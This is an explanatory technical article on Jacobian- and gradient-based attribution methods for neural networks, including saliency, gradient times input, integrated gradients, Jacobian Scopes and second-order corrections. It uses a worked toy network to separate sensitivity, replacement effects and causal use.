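# Jacobian-based attribution in neural networks: what a first-order sensitivity score shows about causal use

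## Jacobians, representations and causal use

Jacobian-based attribution is a family of methods for working out which internal parts of a neural network matter to its output. A network computes its output from an input through a long series of intermediate results. The methods use derivatives to measure how fast the output would change if one of those results changed very slightly, and they build a score from that rate. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every intermediate result, so the scores take little compute even on large language models, where testing each part by experiment is slow. People who compute these scores often conclude that the network uses the parts with high scores. This causal claim needs care because "uses" has several meanings, and a derivative is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

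### Activations, directions and the residual stream

A network is a chain of functions, $f = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The network's activation at an internal point consists of the numbers it computes there for a given input. It often helps to split the network at one such point, as Harding does in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). The upstream part maps an input $s$ to an activation vector $h(s)$, and the downstream part maps $h(s)$ to the output.

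A representation is the part of an activation that carries particular information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Researchers call the individual numbers in an activation vector neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) points out that interpretable features often don't line up with neurons, which is why many studies look for representations in directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. If $v$ is a unit vector along it, the amount of the feature present in the activation $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$. Several directions together span a subspace.

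Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of treating that vector as a "residual stream". An embedding matrix supplies the vector's starting value, each layer reads from it and adds a result back, and after the last layer an unembedding matrix turns it into logits, one score for each token the model could produce next. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. Information that an early layer writes into the stream can remain there for many layers, and later layers may never read it.

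### The Jacobian and a worked example

For a function with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and outputs $f_1, \dots, f_m$, the Jacobian at a point $x$ is the matrix of partial derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial f_i / \partial x_j$. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes per unit of change in one input, with the other inputs held still. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

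If a function has a single output, such as one logit, its Jacobian has one row, the gradient. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a composition is the matrix product of the Jacobians of its component functions, $J_{g \circ f}(x) = J_g(f(x))\, J_f(x)$.

A network with two inputs and two internal units is enough to show all of this. Let ReLU be the function that keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero, and let

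$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2.$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the activation is $h = (3, 1)$ and the output is $y = 6$. The derivatives of $y$ with respect to $h$ are $(1, 3)$, straight from the last formula. Both units are in their positive range, so the Jacobian of $h$ with respect to $x$ has rows $(2, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

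The two inputs have equal derivatives, but $x_1$ affects $y$ only through $h_1$, while $x_2$ affects it through both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Raising $x_2$ lowers $y$ by 1 per unit through $h_1$ and raises it by 3 per unit through $h_2$, and the chain rule adds these effects to give a derivative of 2.

The output's sensitivity to a direction is the dot product of the gradient with that direction. If $y = h_1 + 3h_2$, moving $h$ along $(3, -1)$ does not change $y$, since $1 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot (-1) = 0$, although $y$ is sensitive to each unit alone. So a score for a neuron and a score for a direction measure the output's sensitivity to different changes in the same activation.

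All these numbers were computed at one point. If $x_2$ rises from 1 to 6, the gradient predicts $y = 16$, but the network gives 18 because $h_1$ reaches zero when $x_2$ is 4 and cannot fall further. The gradient can also miss the effect of a unit turning on. At $x = (1, 3)$, $h_1$ is off and the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is zero, yet raising $x_1$ to 3 raises $y$ from 9 to 12. This is an example of saturation, where the slope is near zero although a large change in the input would change the output.

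### Interventions

Causal claims need a definition of what it means to change a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the standard one, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal system is a set of equations, one per variable. An intervention that sets a variable $X$ to a constant $x$ replaces the equation for $X$ with $X = x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this as $do(X = x)$.

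Setting a variable is different from observing it. A low barometer reading goes with storms because falling air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Similarly, in the two-unit network, suppose $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 \geq 0$. If we observe $h_2 = 0$, we can infer that $x_2 = 0$, so $h_1 = 4$ and $y = 4$. But if we set $h_2$ to 0 during the run on $(2, 1)$, $h_1$ stays at 3 and $y$ is 3.

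The philosopher James Woodward, in work with Christopher Hitchcock, states conditions for an intervention that tests whether $X$ causes $Y$. The intervention must take full control of $X$. It must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, as giving a pill does when the patient's expectation of treatment, rather than the drug, causes the recovery. It must not share a cause with $Y$ that affects $Y$ by another route. It must also leave the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those that lie between $X$ and $Y$.

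These conditions are hard to meet in biology or economics but look easy to meet in a neural network. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as a complete causal graph, and a few lines of code can stop a run at any node, overwrite the activation and let the rest of the network compute from the new value. An ablation is an intervention that removes a representation by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs or to its value on a random input. The choice of replacement value can change the result. In the example, setting $h_2$ to zero halves $y$, but if the average of $h_2$ over some data set were 1, setting it to that average would leave $y$ at 6.

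The code controls the vector exactly, but most causal claims about networks concern the information in the vector. One activation can carry many kinds of information at once, so an edit meant to remove one kind may disturb another. If it does, the output changes by a route that doesn't involve the information being tested, much as it does with the placebo.

Jacobian-based scores are more than correlations, because a derivative with respect to an activation measures the causal effect of a vanishingly small intervention on that activation. The value of 3 for $h_2$ is the limit of the change in $y$ per unit change in $h_2$, as someone raises $h_2$ by smaller and smaller amounts while holding $h_1$ and the input fixed.

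### Total effects, direct effects and mediation

A cause can act along several routes, so its effect can be measured in several ways. The total effect of a change includes everything that follows from it. In the example, lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 2 reduces $y$ from 6 to 4, a total effect of −2. Mediation analysis divides that effect according to whether it passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator. With $h_1$ as the mediator, the direct effect is the change in $y$ when $x_2$ is lowered but $h_1$ is held at its old value of 3. This reduces $h_2$ to 0 and $y$ to 3, so the direct effect is −3. The indirect effect is the change in $y$ when $x_2$ stays at 1 but $h_1$ is set to 4, the value it would have if $x_2$ were lowered. This raises $y$ to 7, so the indirect effect is +1.

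Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because $y$ is a weighted sum. In a nonlinear system they may not, and the traditional way of isolating a direct effect, holding the intermediate variables constant, has no counterpart for indirect effects. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gave definitions of both effects that also work in nonlinear systems, by setting the intermediate variables to the values they would naturally have had under the other input. Vig and colleagues applied those definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They edited the gender cues in a sentence and measured how much of the resulting change in gender bias flowed through a given neuron or attention head (a component that moves information between token positions), and how much flowed through other paths.

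A direct effect is defined relative to a chosen set of mediators. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ together are the mediators, the direct effect of the input is zero, since $y$ depends on nothing else. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network built to have this property, with a layer of concept representations as the only path from input to output. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream at one token position is not the only path, because other positions also carry information to the output. A representation at that position can therefore mediate an effect without being its main mediator.

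The effects of an input along different routes can also cancel. Suppose $h_2$ has a weight of 1 in the output instead of 3, so that $y = h_1 + h_2$. At $x = (2, 1)$ the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_2$ is now $-1 + 1 = 0$, and the output stays at 4 for any $x_2$ between 0 and 4, so $x_2$ has no total effect over that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry handles such cases by distinguishing total causes from direct ones. Here $x_2$ is a direct cause of $y$ because, with $h_1$ held fixed, changing $x_2$ still changes the output through $h_2$.

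### Four claims about a representation

With these pieces in place, it is possible to separate four things that people may mean when they call a representation important.

1. The information is decodable from it: an outside reader can recover the information from the activation.
2. The output is sensitive to it: a very small change in the representation changes the output.
3. Replacing it changes the output: an intervention that sets it to some definite other value makes a difference.
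4. The network uses it: later computation reads the information, and the behaviour in question depends on that information.

The usual test of decodability is a probing classifier. Researchers take activations from a trained network and train a second classifier to predict some property from them (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). The probe's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is at least as large as the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known, so a low loss guarantees some minimum mutual information between the property and the activation. But how low the loss can get depends on the type of probe allowed. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but only a complicated decoder could extract it at that stage. Many researchers therefore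 use only linear probes, on the assumption that the rest of the network can read only what is linearly available.

A probe can decode information from a unit even when the network's output does not depend on that unit. Suppose we add a third unit to the example, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, and give it a weight of zero in the output. For positive inputs, a probe recovers $x_1$ perfectly from $h_3$, but the derivative of $y$ with respect to $h_3$ is zero, and replacing $h_3$ with any other value leaves $y$ unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites less extreme cases, including work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not need. It also cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals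 predicted how people categorised the object.

An output can be sensitive to an activation even when replacing that activation with a particular value leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the layers after some activation $h$ compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, which rises from $h = 0$ to $h = 1$ and then falls at the same rate. At $h = 0.5$, the slope is 1 and the output is 0.5. Replacing $h$ with 1.5 also gives an output of 0.5. A different replacement value would have changed the output, so a claim about replacement has to name the value. Conversely, at a saturated point the slope is zero, but a large replacement can still change the output. The four claims therefore do not form a sequence in which each implies the one before it.

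The remaining gap is the hardest to close by experiment, because replacing an activation can change the output without showing that the model uses the information the activation carries. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model has to continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". A researcher then edits the activation to erase whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model now splits its probability evenly between "is" and "are", that is good evidence that it was using number to choose the verb. If it switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output has changed a great deal, but the model is plainly still using number to choose the verb. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in neuroscience. Silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon sing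 again. The sudden silencing had disturbed the circuits downstream, so the lost song was poor evidence about what the region does.

### What "use" has to mean

Harding turns these considerations into a test. On a given input, the network uses the information that $h$ carries about a property $Z$ if its output gets worse "in an expected way" after an intervention $a$ that meets two conditions. First, $a$ must increase the entropy of every successful probe $g_Z$ that is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers read $Z$, so that $H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h))$. Second, $a$ must leave the predictions of probes for every other property $Y$ almost unchanged. The second condition guards against the placebo problem, and the requirement of an expected change rules out the "was" and "were" case.

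Nobody can run this test in full, because it covers all plausible probes and all other properties. Harding offers it as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. An experiment comes closer to it by making a more specific prediction. A Stanford AI Lab post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers and may store the sum of the first two in one internal state. If the network runs on 1, 3 and 5, but with that state replaced by the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the hypothesis predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than an output that only differs from the usual 9.

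Causal use, then, means that the network's later computation reads the information a representation carries, and that the behaviour in question depends on it. Whether information is used can therefore vary with the behaviour. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat finding its way through but important to it finding a place to climb out. They also note that some authors count a state as used when it influences another internal system, such as working memory, with no visible effect on behaviour; the definition here is narrower. It does not require the information to be correct, since a network can rely on information that is wrong. Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation a separate criterion for calling something a representation, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops that criterion, partly on the ground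 that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task. This disagreement does not affect the definition of use.

Readers of Jacobian-based scores commonly infer from a high score that the network uses the representation. The score measures sensitivity, at one input or averaged over many. Using it to predict the effect of replacing an activation requires an assumption about the shape of the function between the current value and the new one. Inferring use from that effect requires a further assumption, that the replacement changed the information of interest and little else. In the two-unit network, the first assumption holds for $h$ because $y$ is linear in it, so the derivatives $(1, 3)$ give the exact effect of any replacement. In networks with many nonlinear layers, how closely the first assumption holds depends on the network, the representation and the size of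 the change.

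## How first-order scores are computed

Multiplying Jacobians by hand is easy in a network with two units, but in a large network the matrices are too big to write down. Software instead computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to one operation of a program at a time. How it does this determines which scores take little computation.

### One row per backward pass

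The Jacobian of a network with $L$ layers is the product of its layers' Jacobians, $J = J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_1$. Multiplying it on the left by a row vector $w^\top$ with one entry per output gives a vector-Jacobian product, $w^\top J$. If we compute this from left to right, starting with $w^\top J_L$, each step multiplies a row vector by a matrix and gives another row vector, so we never multiply two matrices together. If $w$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the product is row $i$ of the Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of output $i$ with respect to every input.

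In the two-unit network at $(2, 1)$, the backward pass starts with a 1 at $y$, computes the derivatives $(1, 3)$ for the hidden units, and uses them to compute the derivatives $(2, 2)$ for the inputs. The derivatives for the hidden units therefore require no extra computation. The backward pass depends on which ReLUs were on, so the software first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, with the network's error as the output.

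Automatic differentiation can also run forwards, carrying a small change in one input through the network to give a column of the Jacobian. As *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) notes, this needs no stored activations but takes a separate pass for each input. Margossian (2018), in *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation*, says a backward pass takes at most four times the arithmetic of the function itself, however many inputs there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports timings for a physics formula with 50 inputs. The backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula once, the forward method nearly 8 times as long, and nudging the inputs one by one almost 29 times as long.

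The backward method is efficient only when there are few outputs. A full Jacobian with $m$ outputs takes $m$ backward passes. The passes can share one set of stored activations, but *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the computation still grows at least in proportion to $m$. If a language model's vectors have 2,000 entries, the Jacobian from one token's starting vector to the final vector has four million entries and takes 2,000 backward passes. Most scores avoid this by explaining a single number, which can be one output or a weighted sum of outputs, $u \cdot f(x)$. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) treats this sum as a function in its own right and differentiates it in one pass. The Jacobian lens is an exception because it needs the full matrix.

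### The plain gradient

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* as an explanation of single predictions, where $f$ is the probability a classifier assigns to a class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability at that input, and the size shows how fast.

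Their main test used a classifier (a Gaussian process, not a neural network) that predicted whether a molecule causes mutations. Epoxides, a type of chemical group, usually make a molecule more likely to cause them. The gradient for the epoxide feature was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained an epoxide, but slightly negative for almost all the steroids. Chemists already knew that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids, so the gradients correctly showed a local exception that a single importance score for the whole data set would have hidden.

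Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They took the gradient of a class's logit $S_c$ with respect to every pixel of an image $I$, dropped the signs and kept the largest value across the colour channels $k$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|.$$

One backward pass gives the whole map, called a saliency map. To test whether the bright pixels fell on the object, researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their method got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained without any boxes. The maps therefore carry a good deal of information about where the object is. The competition did not test whether the network relies on those pixels.

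The score also depends on whether the output being differentiated is a logit or a probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that a unit which adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities. The gradient of any one logit with respect to that unit can still be large.

In the two-unit network, the gradient is $(2, 2)$, which isn't enough to determine how much of the output of 6 to credit to each input.

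### Gradient times input

To estimate how much each input contributes to the output, the usual first step is to multiply the derivative with respect to that input by the input's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show how this product differs from the derivative alone, using two investments whose total value in ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000.

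In a nonlinear network the product is an estimate. The first-order approximation from the previous section, applied to the change $\delta = -x_i$ in one input, gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) \approx x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

so the score estimates how much the output would fall if that input alone became zero. It costs one backward pass for all inputs together, while actually setting each input to zero costs a forward run per input.

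At $(2, 1)$ the scores are $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ for $x_2$, which sum to the output of 6. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers $y$ by 2, which matches its score. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers $y$ by only 3, because $h_1$ turns off when $x_1$ reaches 0.5 and lowering $x_1$ further has no effect. Scores can therefore sum to the output even when they are not all right. They do so here because the network has ReLUs and no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. If we added 10 to the formula for $y$, the scores would still be 4 and 2, but the output would be 16.

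The same formula works for hidden units. Here $h = (3, 1)$ and the derivatives are $(1, 3)$, so each unit scores 3, and setting either one to zero does lower $y$ by 3. Attribution patching, a method for estimating the effect of replacing activations, uses the same product but replaces $x_i$ with the difference between two activations.

One drawback of multiplying the gradient by the input is that an input of zero always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If the image format codes black as 0, the attribution map can never highlight the ball, even if the classifier correctly identifies it.

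### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both scores fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-input network

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although setting $x$ to zero would take the output from 1 to 0.

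Shrikumar and colleagues found what looks like the same failure in a trained network. They generated DNA sequences and labelled a sequence positive only if it contained two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Each negative sequence contained one of the patterns, so a network had to detect both to do well, and theirs did well. Yet in a positive sequence they examined, gradient times input gave little credit to GATA.

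Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a route to the input and not only at its end. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input meant to represent the absence of any signal, and the method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average derivative along the line. For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$. For the two-unit network with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, both units stay on along the line to $(2, 1)$, so the gradient is always $(2, 2)$ and the scores are again 4 and 2.

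The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, users approximate the integral with an average over $m$ points, which takes $m$ backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points for an error below 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation model. To check the approximation, they recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference in output and adding points if the two don't match.

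They also require that two networks which compute the same function get the same scores. An alternative method from Shrikumar and colleagues, DeepLIFT, breaks this rule. DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with its average slope between the baseline and the actual input, and then multiplies these along the chain. Consider two ways of writing one function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

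At $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The rule that networks with the same outputs must get the same scores is sensible for scores on inputs. However, scores that follow it cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same answers through different internal representations, and researchers interested in causal use often want to make that distinction.

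The method has led to discoveries about networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This prompted them to inspect the architecture, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds, so the model treated those atoms identically.

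### What the baseline decides

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline among the input features, so the scores depend on the baseline. For the function that is flat at $x = 2$, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 1 gives 0, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. All three scores are correct because each measures the change in output from a different baseline.

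With several inputs, the baseline also changes how credit is divided among them. In the two-unit network, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ changes the scores from 4 and 2 to 3 and 0. The second input now scores zero because it has the same value at both ends of the line, although the output is still sensitive to it. A black baseline gives the black ball a score of zero for the same reason.

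Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output close to zero, such as a black image. A low output is not enough, because tampering with a few pixels can give an image a low score for "elephant", and attribution scores computed from that baseline would partly reflect the tampering. For text, they use vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any text. Choosing a baseline for an internal activation is much like choosing the replacement value in an ablation.

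The scores also depend on the route. Suppose we go from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ one input at a time. If $x_1$ changes first, it raises $y$ by 4, and $x_2$ then adds 2. If $x_2$ changes first, it raises $y$ by 3, and $x_1$ then adds another 3. Both routes satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But they acknowledge that averaging over all the orders in which inputs could change, as Shapley values do in game theory, also satisfies their axioms. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero, the straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews later proofs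 that use other sets of axioms to single out integrated gradients, and notes that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

An integrated gradient is an input's share of the change in output when all the inputs move together from the baseline to their actual values. It differs from the effect of replacing one input while the rest keep their values. In the two-unit network, $x_1$ has a share of 4, but replacing it alone with zero lowers the output by 3.

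SmoothGrad averages gradients too, but over random points near the input:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's derivative can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person. Averaging the derivatives over about 50 noisy copies of an image, with $\sigma$ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, gave cleaner maps. They judged the maps by eye, so the result is stronger evidence about legibility than about the network. Averaging also does little to correct for saturation. If inputs to the flat function range from 0 to 2, 20% noise means $\sigma = 0.4$. At $x = 2$, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies then land where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.006.

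### Jacobian Scopes

These methods were mostly developed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. In a language model, many different next tokens are often reasonable. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, adapt the gradient to this setting. Let $x_t$ be the vector for the input token at position $t$, let $s$ be the model's final vector at the position where it predicts the next token, and let $J_t = \partial s / \partial x_t$. For a chosen direction $v$, the influence of token $t$ is

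$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2.$$

To first order, this is the most that $v \cdot s$ can change per unit change in $x_t$, in any direction. Since $v^\top J_t$ is a vector-Jacobian product, one backward pass gives the influence of every token. In one reported example, the pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, less than half the time of the forward run.

The three variants differ only in $v$. Semantic Scope uses the row of the unembedding matrix for one target token, so it measures the sensitivity of that token's logit and is similar to Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map. In one example, a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, while its prediction of "conservative" was most sensitive to "the South".

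Fisher Scope concerns the whole distribution $p$ over next tokens. The natural measure of a change in $p$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the actual input is therefore zero, and a first-order score for it would be zero for every token. Liu and colleagues go to the second order, where a small change $\delta$ in $x_t$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) W,$$

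with $W$ as the unembedding matrix. $F$ needs no further passes through the network, because it depends only on $W$ and the probabilities. They take $v$ to be its leading eigenvector, the direction in which a small change in $s$ alters the distribution most. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity in $F$. Using the top 256 directions took 256 times as many backward passes and improved the results only slightly.

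Temperature Scope sets $v$ to the direction of $s$. Lengthening $s$ without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the prediction more sharply peaked, so this variant finds the tokens that control that sharpness.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens by setting their vectors to zero, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models on 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the whole passage, and from a set of German-to-English translations. They then compared the best Scope with the better of two older methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The best Scope clearly won in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data set. The comparison somewhat favours the Scopes, because it takes the best of three Scopes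 but the better of only two older methods on the same passages. In a second run, they replaced the tokens with a filler token, called padding, instead of setting their vectors to zero. Some of the results are below, where more negative numbers mean a larger fall.

| Model and data | Replacement | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic | Fisher | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
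| Llama-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.61 | −1.63 | −1.69 | −1.69 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Zeros | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.67 | −1.66 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | Padding | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zeros | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −1.20 | −0.99 |
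| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.46 | −0.48 |

Every gradient-based score beat random choice, usually by a wide margin, so sensitivity is a useful guide to which tokens matter when removed. The differences between the scores are less reliable. On Gemma-3 1B, for example, integrated gradients did much worse than the other scores when zeros were used but matched them when padding was used.

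Liu and colleagues also examined why integrated gradients often did badly. Near the all-zeros baseline, where the input resembles no real text, the gradients were large and dominated the average. They were concentrated on the first few tokens, which language models tend to attend to regardless of content. With 20 points along the line, the method also took about 20 times as much computation as Semantic Scope.

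They argue that success on this test implies that local sensitivity is "a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance". The test supports that for whole input tokens, which they removed in groups. They did not intervene on internal representations, and removing a token removes all the information it carries at once. They list "linearized causality" as one limitation, meaning that the Scopes describe cause and effect only in the neighbourhood where the network is roughly linear. This also applies to Fisher Scope, which is second-order in the change to the distribution but still treats the network as linear. A token whose effect has saturated can therefore score low on all three Scopes even if deleting it would change the prediction.

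## What mathematics says a derivative can establish

A derivative gives causal information because it is the limit of an intervention's effect per unit change in the input, as that change shrinks to zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this takes few causal assumptions because a computer program's inputs cause its output. The effect of setting an input is therefore whatever the function returns for the new value. Their example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. Knowing $x_2$ is enough to predict the output perfectly on this data. Shapley values that use this correlation to fill in missing inputs give $x_2$ a score of 0.25 when both inputs are 1, the same as $x_1$, although the output doesn't depend on $x_2$. If they fill in each missing input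 independently of the other, as an intervention would, $x_2$ scores 0, which is also the derivative with respect to $x_2$.

If the derivative is nonzero at an input, some small enough change to the activation would change the output on that input. A claim of causal use also concerns the values the activation takes on other inputs and the information those values carry.

### From a small change to a replacement

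Most experiments replace an activation $a$ with a definite other value, $a + \delta$. Let $M(a)$ be the output as a function of that activation, with the input and everything else in the run fixed. The Taylor expansion relates the effect of the replacement to the derivatives at $a$:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the first-order estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with $a$. $\Phi$ is the remainder.

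The function $M(a) = a - a^2$ has a gradient of 1 at $a = 0$, so the first-order estimate of the effect of increasing $a$ by 1 is 1. The true effect is 0, because $M(1) = M(0) = 0$. The second derivative is −2, which makes the second-order term −1, and adding it gives the exact answer because this function has no higher-order terms. The first-order estimate is much more accurate for an increase of 0.1, where it gives 0.1 and the true effect is 0.09, an error of about 10%.

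Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the expansion to flag first-order estimates that may be unreliable. They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, but near 1, curvature could cancel the estimate or change its sign. In the example, the ratio is exactly 1. Computing the second-order term takes only one more backward pass, because software can differentiate the number $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ without writing out $H$.

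The correction can also make an estimate worse. For $M(a) = a - a^2 + a^3$, with the same starting point and the same change, the true effect and the first-order estimate are both 1, but the second-order estimate is 0. Zhang and Wang bound the error $\Phi(\delta)$ that remains after the correction. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance between the old and new values, then $|\Phi(\delta)| \leq L_3 \lVert \delta \rVert^3 / 6$. In the cubic example $L_3 = 6$, so the bound is 1, equal to the actual error.

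Their remedy is to split the replacement into $K$ equal steps and compute a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each, which divides the bound by $K^2$. In the cubic example, two steps give an estimate of 0.75 and reduce the error from 1 to 0.25. Like integrated gradients, and unlike a single derivative, this method gains accuracy by evaluating the network at new activations. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also treat curvature at the starting point as incomplete evidence. One version of their method estimates that curvature with random probes, then uses the estimate as a signal for learning a correction rather than as the correction itself.

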